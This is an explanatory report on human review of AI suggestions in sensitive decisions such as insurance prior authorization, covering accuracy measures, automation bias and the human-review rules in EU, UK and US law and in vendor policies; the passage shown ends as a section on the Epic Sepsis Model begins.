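# Human review of AI outputs in sensitive decisions, and accuracy guarantees from vendors

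## Sensitive decisions, accuracy measures and automation bias: the basic terms

Organisations use artificial intelligence to suggest outcomes in sensitive decisions, which are decisions that have a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, such as those about medical care, insurance, credit, jobs, benefits and immigration status. Vendors of these systems seldom guarantee how often the suggestions will be right. Laws, contracts and vendors' usage policies often call instead for mandatory human review, which means that a person must examine each suggestion, and have the power to change it, before it takes effect.

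Many health insurers require prior authorization, which means they decide whether to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. For example, a doctor might ask for a scan or a course of chemotherapy. Software compares the request and the patient's records with the coverage rules and suggests approving or refusing. A nurse or physician on the insurer's staff then looks at the suggestion. The company that built the software is the vendor. The EU AI Act calls it the "provider", a word that in American health care means a hospital or a doctor. The insurer is the deployer, since it uses the system in its own decisions and is responsible for them. The staff clinician is the reviewer, and the patient is the affected person.

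Vendors sometimes do part of the deployer's work. In a US government pilot in six states, AI companies themselves administer prior authorization for certain services in traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an overview by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers the pilot and a survey in which 84% of the responding insurers used AI or machine learning for some task. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% of large health insurers in a 2024 survey used such tools for prior authorization in particular. It also finds that many insurers keep no record of how accurate their models are.

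### Where the person stands in the process

"Human review" can describe four quite different arrangements, and a buyer needs to know which one is on offer.

In the simplest arrangement, the system decides alone. The software applies the rules and sends the decision letter without anyone at the insurer reading the file. This does not require sophisticated AI. KFF describes a US Department of Labor case against a claims administrator that allegedly used an automated process to deny claims in bulk, without reviewing medical need individually. The case ended in a settlement fund for the patients.

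Alternatively, the system suggests an outcome and a person decides. This is suggestion-only use in the full sense, because nothing happens to the request until the reviewer acts. But a buyer can learn little from the label about how carefully the reviewer thinks before acting. Mello and colleagues report concerns that an AI-written summary of the file gives the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer, and that insurers press reviewers to follow the recommendation. In hiring, many British employers described their recruitment tools as decision support, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, found evidence that the tools were often making the decisions in practice, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. The next section covers what the law counts as real review.

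A third arrangement has the system sort the cases, so that a person sees only some of them. Insurers favour a version in which software approves the clear requests and passes the rest to a clinician. Their trade association, AHIP, has promised that AI will speed up approvals and will not refuse care on grounds of medical necessity without a clinician's review, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025). (A patients' rights group replied that the commitments largely repeat existing obligations.) This sorting is suggestion-only for refusals and fully automatic for approvals. That split is sensible if wrong refusals are the main worry, because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. But software can also refuse the requests it classifies as obvious failures and leave clinicians only the borderline files. Binns and Veale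 (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, raise this as a legal problem, because a process may have adequate human input overall while some of the people it covers get a wholly automated decision. Sorting may even be the decision itself, as when a system ranks patients for care by predicted risk. ICO's *What is ADM?* gives this example and treats it as automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved.

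Finally, a person may review a refusal only after a complaint. The refusal has already taken effect by then, so this is not suggestion-only use. The review also depends on the patient objecting, and few do. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals in 2024, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. The Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) notes that many patients do not know they can appeal. It follows a Kentucky teacher with bile duct cancer whose insurer repeatedly refused a liver transplant, then approved it after she got help with her appeal. The article does not indicate that AI made the refusals, but it illustrates what is at stake when review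 happens only after a refusal.

Real insurers combine these. A clinician may review every suggested refusal, and the patient may still appeal afterwards.

### What "accurate" can mean

Suppose the insurer runs its system on 1,000 past requests, and a panel of clinicians reads each full file to decide the right answer. In testing, a "positive" is a case that the system flags as having the feature it tests for. This system tests for requests that fail the coverage rules, so a positive is a suggested refusal. The figures below are invented.

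| | Request fails the rules | Request meets the rules |
|---|---|---|
| System suggests refusal | 90 | 45 |
| System suggests approval | 10 | 855 |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the condition is present, here the 100 of 1,000 requests that fail the rules, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of failing requests that the system finds, 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of valid requests that it correctly lets through, 855 of 900, or 95%. The 45 patients in the top right cell are false positives, whose treatment the insurer should cover but the system would refuse. The 10 in the bottom left are false negatives. Accuracy is the share of all suggestions that are right, (90 + 855) ÷ 1,000, or 94.5%.

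That last number, which a sales presentation is likely to lead with, is less reassuring than it sounds. A system that approved every request without reading it would score 90%. Of the 135 refusals this system suggests, 45 are wrong, or one in three.

The share of suggested refusals that are wrong depends on the base rate. Suppose an insurer uses the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, but only 2% of its requests fail the rules. In every 1,000 requests, the system now finds 18 of the 20 bad ones and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 good ones. Accuracy rises slightly, to 94.9%, but the share of suggested refusals that are wrong rises from a third to nearly three quarters. A figure measured on one population of patients may therefore be a poor guide to another. The reported figures also depend on how the vendor defines a positive. If it means a request that meets the rules, the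 vendor will report a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% for the same system.

These measures require right answers to compare with, and the convenient substitutes are bad ones. Mello and colleagues warn that tools trained on an insurer's own past decisions, the most tempting substitute, can treat old refusals as correct and entrench them. A test against the same records would mostly measure agreement with the insurer's habits. Published statistics don't show which decisions were right either. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers refused between 12% and 18% of standard requests on average, depending on the type of plan. That rate includes wrong refusals, so it is not the base rate. On appeal, insurers reversed 67% of contested refusals in Medicare Advantage and 43% in the plans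 sold on the federal insurance marketplace. These are not error rates, because people who appeal are not typical and, as KFF points out, some of the original requests may simply have lacked a document.

A confidence score is the system's own rating of how likely an output is to be right. Many systems attach one to each output, such as 0.97 for a suggestion to refuse. If the clinicians' panel reviewed 100 suggestions with that score and agreed with 85, the measured accuracy at 0.97 would be 85%, and anyone who read the score as a 97% chance of being right would trust it too much. This matters most where the insurer sorts cases by score, because the cut-off then determines which patients' cases a person reads.

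### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking, even against other evidence. It produces two kinds of mistake.

A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion. For example, the system suggests refusing a spinal scan because the patient has not tried physiotherapy, and the reviewer signs the refusal without opening the physiotherapist's notes, which are forty pages into the file. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, software that is supposed to mark urgent requests fails to mark one, so the reviewer leaves it in the ordinary queue, where a Medicare Advantage plan in 2025 had 14 days to answer instead of 72 hours.

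Not every bad outcome of this sort is automation bias. If the notes never reached the insurer, the reviewer who agreed with the refusal was wrong but had nothing to check it against. The reviewer might also have made the same mistake without the system. Some researchers therefore count only cases where a person first gave the right answer alone, then dropped it for the system's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did this with pathologists. This measure separates automation bias from other errors, but it is narrow because a reviewer at an insurer usually sees the suggestion before forming any view.

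The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, and the psychologist Linda Skitka studied what happened as cockpit computers took over work such as plotting fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots in simulated flights and described the bias as the use of automated cues in place of vigilant information seeking. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gave students the same simulated events with and without a warning aid. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and those without it missed 0.18, so the boredom of monitoring instruments does not alone explain the misses. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded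 that the bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training cannot prevent it. The conclusion about training may be too strong, since Skitka and colleagues had found in a study of two-person crews that training reduced commission errors, though not omission errors.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, and researchers disagree on how to separate them. For Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones draw attention away from the automated one. They see it as overlapping with automation bias, with attention central to both. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, instead separate the two by type of failure, linking automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. This would exclude omission errors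 from automation bias. This report follows the older usage, in which automation bias includes both types of error. The word "complacency" also implies some blame, which may be undeserved. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that what looks like complacency often results from complicated reasoning under uncertainty, shaped by the case, the operator's skill and the design of the tool. An insurer that assumes its reviewers are lazy will probably discipline them when the problem is the screen layout.

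Anchoring is the pull of a first piece of information on a later judgement, whether or not that information is any good. It shows up best in decisions about quantities. Suppose a reviewer would have allowed 10 days of inpatient rehabilitation, the system suggests 4, and the reviewer settles on 7. Researchers express the shift as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

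which here is (7 − 10) ÷ (4 − 10), or 0.5. A value of 0 means that the reviewer ignored the advice and 1 that the reviewer adopted it whole. The formula has no term for the correct answer. A weight of 0.5 is therefore not a fault in itself. It helps the patient when the system was nearer the truth and harms the patient when it was not.

People can also rely on advice too little. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, when moving halfway would generally have been reasonable for independent, well-meant advice. At the insurer, a reviewer who distrusts the software might overturn suggestions that were right. This makes it harder to judge reviewers by how often they disagree with the system. A high override rate, the share of all suggestions that reviewers change, could result from careful checking or undue distrust,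 and a low one could mean that the suggestions were good.

If a clinician reviews all 135 suggested refusals, 45 of which are wrong, and corrects 40 of the errors, five patients wrongly lose their treatment at this stage. If the clinician corrects only five, 40 patients do. The system's accuracy is the same in both cases, but the detection rate, the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer corrects, is 89% in the first and 11% in the second. With no reviewer, and appeals at the Medicare Advantage rate, only about 16 of the 135 refusals would ever reach a person. If a vendor will not promise an accuracy figure, the insurer cannot be sure even how many of the suggested refusals are wrong, and the patient then depends on the clinician to catch the errors.

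## Which decisions need a human reviewer, and what counts as review

An insurer may need a clinician to check refusals suggested by its software, depending on where the patient lives, what the insurer is deciding and whose model the software uses. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal that is based on medical necessity. The EU AI Act mostly requires that a person be able to step in. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions don't apply if a person is properly involved.

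### Working out which rules apply

A buyer should first write down the outcome for the person, such as a refused scan or a refused loan, because most of the rules depend on it. Vendors tend to describe what the software does instead, such as summarising records or scoring applications. The buyer should also list any earlier step in which software ranks, scores or filters people, because a court may treat that step as the decision.

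Next, the buyer needs to know where the affected people are. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, can bind a company outside the EU that offers services to people inside it. According to the law firm Cooley, the AI Act can apply when someone uses a system's output in the EU. In American health insurance, the rules depend on the type of plan as well as the state. Many large employers pay their staff's medical costs themselves, and a federal law, ERISA, generally exempts their plans from state insurance law. Medicare Advantage has its own federal rules.

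The buyer can then look for laws on automated decisions, on AI and on the sector. Sector law is the easiest to miss, because it may apply whether or not software made the suggestion.

Vendors' usage policies come last, including those of any vendor whose model is built into another company's product. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, binds the end users of products that contain its model Claude. An insurer that buys prior authorization software from a specialist firm may have to ask which model it runs on.

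These requirements are cumulative. A Californian insurer whose software runs on Claude must satisfy both the state's insurance statute and Anthropic's policy, and complying with one does not excuse a breach of the other.

### European data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Automated decisions can use health data and other sensitive data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A deployer can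 therefore involve a person before the decision, or automate it under an exception and usually have a person available to review the result.

In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so a signature alone is not enough.

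The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made it harder to argue that a decision is not based "solely" on automated processing. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency for details of the data it held. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was also worried that applicants would lose protection if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision. The applicant could not then get an explanation from the agency, which had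 not made the decision, or from the bank, which did not know how the score was calculated.

The judgment matters to buyers for two reasons. A vendor that supplies scores may have its own duties under Article 22, so it has reason to care how its customers use the scores. And employing a loan officer does not by itself prove that a human made the decision, since a court will look at how closely the outcome follows the score. It is hard to prove whether officers defer to the score, because a low override rate can also mean that the score is good. A deployer that wants to show real review needs records of what the officers looked at, as well as how often they disagreed.

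In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to justify under a contract. This proposal is separate from the AI Act changes described below. A buyer should check the proposal's status before relying on the current wording.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. For decisions about people, these are mostly systems for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and managing workers, assessing creditworthiness, setting terms for life and health insurance, and deciding on public benefits and asylum.

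The list covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) places checking whether a claim is valid under the policy outside that entry. A private insurer's prior authorization software presumably falls outside it too, since it does much the same job before treatment. The software could still be covered if the insurer acts for a public authority, because the Annex has another entry for public benefits and services, including health care. Article 22 of the GDPR can apply in both cases.

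For high-risk systems, two articles cover human oversight. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the duties fall on the vendor. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override or disregard it, and stop the system. The vendor must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. (Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy.)

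The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. In July 2026 EU legislators softened the Act's general duty to train staff in AI, but Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, notes that the stricter competence and training requirements for these reviewers remain.

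The EU AI Act does not generally require human review. A vendor can satisfy Article 14 with a system that people are able to override, even if nobody examines each suggestion before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This check does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match could do the most damage in those uses. A weaker protection still applies to police use. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bars decisions with an adverse legal effect based solely on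 real-time identification, and Article 26 has a similar bar for police use of recorded footage.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias explicitly. They object that the Act makes the vendor responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, when the bias occurs at the deployer, which controls much of the context in which people review. They also point out that the duty is hard to enforce, since proving that a reviewer was biased may require knowing the right answer, and in many sensitive decisions nobody does. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on the bias and hold both vendors and deployers accountable. That seems right to me, but awareness is still a weak remedy, because a vendor could arguably meet this part of Article 14 with a warning and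 some training material.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The dates are still fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension.

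A system on the market before the relevant date is subject to the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that buys an established product in 2027 may therefore use it for years without being subject to the Act's oversight duties, and would have to ask for equivalent features in the contract.

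### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Deployers may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them give their views, get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use health or other sensitive data.

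The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires the deployer to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts. Until they do, the answer depends heavily on the regulator's guidance, including in cases like the British recruitment tools mentioned in the previous section.

### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. For federal agencies, the main document is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before use, an impact assessment, training for operators, suitable human oversight and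 a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in some circumstances. The memorandum does not bind private companies, such as banks.

California's privacy regulations cover private companies that use automated technology for significant decisions about finance, housing, education, jobs and health care. Businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then notify people beforehand, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how the technology was used. These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if the business has a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. This is one of the clearest legal definitions of human involvement, but it is of limited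 use to the insurer in the running example because California's privacy law exempts most patient records that federal health privacy law already covers.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was broader. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, including ones that only assisted a person, and it let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature then postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026 to leave time for a rewrite. Because the 2024 version may not reflect current law, a buyer with customers or job applicants in Colorado should work from the current statute.

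The health insurance statutes are stricter and simpler. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that determination, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review individually each refusal based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. In both states the insurer may still automate approvals.

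In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so deployers still have to follow these laws unless a court or Congress overrides them.

### What Anthropic requires

A vendor's policy can require review where the law doesn't. Anthropic applies its requirements to recommendations in eleven areas: legal matters, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to health care, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. Insurance includes prior authorization and medical necessity.

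In these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone delivers it as advice or uses it to implement a decision. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of the result. The affected individual must also be told clearly that AI was used, but the disclosure need not name the model. Anthropic can restrict or end a customer's access for violations.

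Recommendations wholly favourable to the individual are exempt from review. Where the law permits, a deployer may act without review to pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered, grant eligibility for a health care programme, or grant or continue a public benefit. A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify.

The exemption greatly reduces the workload. In the invented example from the previous section, the system suggested 865 approvals and 135 refusals. If the insurer has 40 hours of clinicians' time, reviewing everything allows 2.4 minutes per file, while reviewing only the refusals allows almost 18. But then nobody checks the approvals, ten of which are wrong. A wrongly granted public benefit can hurt the recipient if the agency later discovers the mistake and demands the money back.

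Loans, jobs and tenancies are not on the list, so a lender using Claude needs a person to review even an approval. Anthropic does not give a reason, but plausible ones are that a loan someone cannot repay does harm, and that choosing one candidate usually means rejecting another.

The requirements don't cover some work related to these decisions, including internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. An insurer could have Claude summarise a patient's file without suggesting an outcome and leave the conclusion to the clinician. The boundary is delicate because a summary can also steer the clinician. In criminal justice, Anthropic prohibits using its models to make or even suggest decisions such as whom to arrest or what sentence to give, even with a human reviewer.

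Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded interactions between businesses. The current policy has no such limit, so deployers who checked it in 2025 have reason to read it again. Other vendors, including OpenAI, set their own terms.

### The tests compared

The table lists what each rule requires of the reviewer. "Not stated" means the rule has no specific requirement on that point, although a court or regulator might infer one.

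| Rule | Competence | Authority | Information | Time per case | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Competent to change the decision | Can change the decision | All relevant data | Not stated | Before the decision, or on request under some exceptions |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Necessary competence and training | Can override the output or stop the system | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | Not stated, but "necessary support" | While the system is in use |
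| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | In taking the decision, or on request if automated |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Training for operators | Able to intervene | Not stated | Not stated | Suited to the use |
| California privacy regulations | Can interpret and use the output | Can make or change the decision | Output and other relevant information | Not stated | Before the decision |
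| California SB 1120 | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | Makes the decision | Provider's recommendation, history and circumstances | Not stated | Before care is refused, delayed or changed |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical director | Independent medical judgement | More than another source's recommendation | Not stated | Before the refusal |
| Anthropic | Training or experience, and any required licence | Can change the recommendation | Enough to review it meaningfully | Not stated | Before advice or action |

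No rule sets a minimum review time, though time is what a busy deployer is most likely to cut. The information requirements partly make up for this. If a file takes ten minutes to read and the log shows the reviewer closed it after 40 seconds, the reviewer cannot have considered all the relevant data. A deployer that must meet several of these rules can combine the strictest entry in each column and add a time allowance based on how long a careful reading takes.

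### When adding a reviewer loosens the rules

Several of these laws place fewer duties on a deployer that has a human reviewer. Under the GDPR, real human involvement means that the decision is no longer "solely" automated, so the specific rights in Article 22 do not apply. In California, it means that the business does not have to offer the notice, the opt-out or the explanation. An earlier draft of the Californian regulations also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision. The agency dropped that language in 2025, so the regulations do not cover many uses in which the technology only makes suggestions.

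American medical device law makes a similar exception. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device, and the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules do not apply to it, if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain medical signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient data or clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them. This last criterion concerns the software's design and intended use, and does not require proof that doctors check the recommendations. In 2022 guidance, the FDA cited automation bias as a reason for caution about software that gives a single answer or supports urgent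 decisions. In January 2026 it relaxed its approach to single recommendations for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate.

The AI Act's exemption is narrower. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, requiring human involvement is not enough to qualify a system. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders could be exempt, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" probably could not. A system that gives a specific recommendation on a case does not count as preparatory, even if a person signs off on the decision. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Vendors assess their own systems, but they must document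 the assessment and register the system in an EU database, where buyers can look it up. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) points out that the guidelines are not binding.

There is a reasonable case for these exits. Rules on automated decisions exist because a machine may refuse someone without anybody considering their circumstances, and a competent reviewer does consider them. Applying the full set of duties to every spreadsheet or search tool that helps an official would cost a great deal and protect few people. The exits also give companies a reason to employ reviewers they might not otherwise hire.

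The same incentive encourages deployers to use the cheapest reviewer who will count. A deployer saves the cost of notices, opt-outs and appeals by adding a person, and saves more if that person works quickly and rarely disagrees with the AI. The people affected then lose their legal protections when they most need them, and they can't easily find out because the evidence is in the deployer's logs. A later section describes nominal review of this kind that has happened in practice.

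The case for an exit is more persuasive if the reviewer catches mistakes, but the legal tests mostly don't measure that. A review by the clinician who corrects only five of 45 wrong refusals could meet all three parts of California's test if the clinician understands the output, reads the other evidence and has authority to change the result. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes regulators' options under the AI Act as ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Checklists are far easier to enforce, but this clinician would pass them.

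An exemption based on human review would be easier to defend if the deployer had to show how often its reviewers catch the system's errors. None of these laws requires that, but a careful buyer should measure the rate anyway and keep the results. If a deployer relies on an exemption and its reviewer turns out to have been nominal, it may have denied notice, an opt-out or an appeal to everyone whose case went through the system.

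## Setting an accuracy threshold and testing whether a system meets it

An accuracy threshold is the lowest measured performance at which an organisation will use a system for a stated task. The rules on human review leave the threshold to the deployer. The EU AI Act comes closest to setting one, but it requires accuracy without specifying a level.

Under Article 15 of the Act, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their life. The vendor must state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. Neither article sets a number, probably because both apply to software as different as tools that rank job applicants and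 tools that help to assess asylum claims. Any single figure would be too low for some uses and unachievable for others.

Technical standards should eventually fill part of the gap, since a vendor that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. But the accuracy standard is not finished, and it is more likely to cover how vendors should choose and report measures than to set a minimum accuracy for a mortgage lender. The Act's high-risk duties probably don't cover the insurer's software anyway, so the insurer has to set its own threshold.

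### Choosing the error and the measure

Some mistakes do more harm than others, so the deployer should first decide which one it most wants to avoid. ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance that the UK regulator is now reviewing, gives the example of software that filters CVs. The employer wastes an interview if the software lets an unqualified candidate through, but a qualified candidate who is rejected loses the chance of a job. For the insurer, the worst error is a suggested refusal for a patient who meets the coverage rules.

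Two measures of that error can give very different figures. In the invented test from the first section, the system wrongly flagged 5% of valid requests, which is the risk to a patient with a valid request. But a third of the refusals it suggested to the reviewer were wrong. The share of flags that are right is called precision, or positive predictive value. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, a guide for public buyers, warns that non-experts sometimes confuse precision with accuracy.

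The gap grows as the base rate falls, even for a much better system. Take one with a sensitivity and a specificity of 99%, and 10,000 cases of which 1% have the condition. The system finds 99 of the 100 real cases. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, which is another 99. Half of its flags are wrong, although 99% of its outputs are right. In general:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

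At this base rate, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.9% for only one flag in ten to be wrong. A vendor's claim of "99% accurate" may be true even if about half of the system's flags, for fraud for example, are wrong. The buyer should ask for sensitivity and specificity separately, then use its own base rate to calculate the share of flags that would be wrong.

### From the human baseline to a threshold

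The deployer also needs to know how often its staff make the same error without the system. Few organisations will have this figure. The insurer could get it by asking a panel of clinicians to decide a sample of old cases without seeing the original decisions, then comparing the panel's decisions with the originals.

Human judgments may be inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on a British clinical exam for physicians in which differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-fail results. In another study it cites, 28 people graded programming work with a shared rubric and agreed about as often as they would by chance. They were inconsistent even when they regraded work they had already graded.

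Matching the staff's accuracy is still not quite good enough, because software repeats its mistakes. If it applies the rule on physiotherapy wrongly, it affects every patient to whom the rule applies, while a clinician who misunderstands the rule affects only the patients whose files they read.

In suggestion-only use, the reviewers' detection rate matters too. A wrong refusal reaches the patient only if the system suggests it and the reviewer misses it, so if the insurer wants to do no worse than its staff did alone:

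highest acceptable share of valid requests flagged = staff error rate ÷ (1 − detection rate)

Suppose the staff alone wrongly refuse 2% of valid requests. If reviewers catch half of the system's errors, the system may flag up to 4% of valid requests, so it needs a specificity of at least 96%. The example system, at 95%, falls short. If reviewers catch only 11%, as the weaker clinician in the first section did, the system may flag only about 2.2% of valid requests. An insurer that has not measured its reviewers has no basis for assuming they catch half. It is more cautious to assume they catch nothing and require a specificity of 98%. A later section explains how to measure reviewers.

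Before testing, the insurer should write down the threshold, the measure, the type of request and what counts as an error. Otherwise, if the system scores 95%, the insurer will be strongly tempted to decide that 95% is good enough.

### Why a 99% score is not 99% accuracy

Many systems let the deployer choose a cut-off, the score above which the system flags a case or reports a match. Vendors often call this a threshold too, and a buyer can easily mistake a cut-off of 99% for a promise of 99% accuracy.

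Amazon's Rekognition software compares a photograph with a database of faces and gives each possible match a similarity score. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of the 535 members of Congress with a database of arrest photographs, and it wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that the default cut-off of 80% was wrong for public safety and that it recommended 99% (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*). *About Face*, by the US watchdog group POGO, notes that an Amazon spokesperson had told reporters the same day that police should use at least 95%.

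A higher cut-off reduces false matches but also misses more real ones. The score measures how alike two pictures are, but the share of matches that are right also depends on how many faces the software searches and how often the wanted person is among them. Suppose, using invented figures, that at a cut-off of 99% the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. If police run 1,000 searches against 500,000 photographs, they get about 500 wrong matches. If the wanted person is in the database in 200 of those searches and the software finds 190 of them, 72% of all the matches are wrong, even though they all scored 99% or more.

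*The facts on facial recognition with artificial intelligence*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), states that police should use the technology only to narrow the field of potential matches for human analysis. Elsewhere, AWS says that an employee's badge combined with a 99% face match needs no human review. That is reasonable because the software makes a single comparison and nearly everyone who presents a badge is its owner.

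Some scores are meant to give the chance that an output is right. A system is calibrated if its outputs with a score of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, points out that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and that many deployed systems discard the score. A system that rates a bone marrow cell 52% likely to be one type and 48% likely to be another may report only the first, though the cell's type could decide whether a patient starts chemotherapy. Gitau prefers systems that refer a case to an expert when the score falls below a cut-off. That only works if the buyer has checked the calibration on its own cases, because an overconfident system will refer too few.

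### Testing on local cases

People who argue for local testing usually cite the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health record software to many American hospitals, released the model in 2018. It gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

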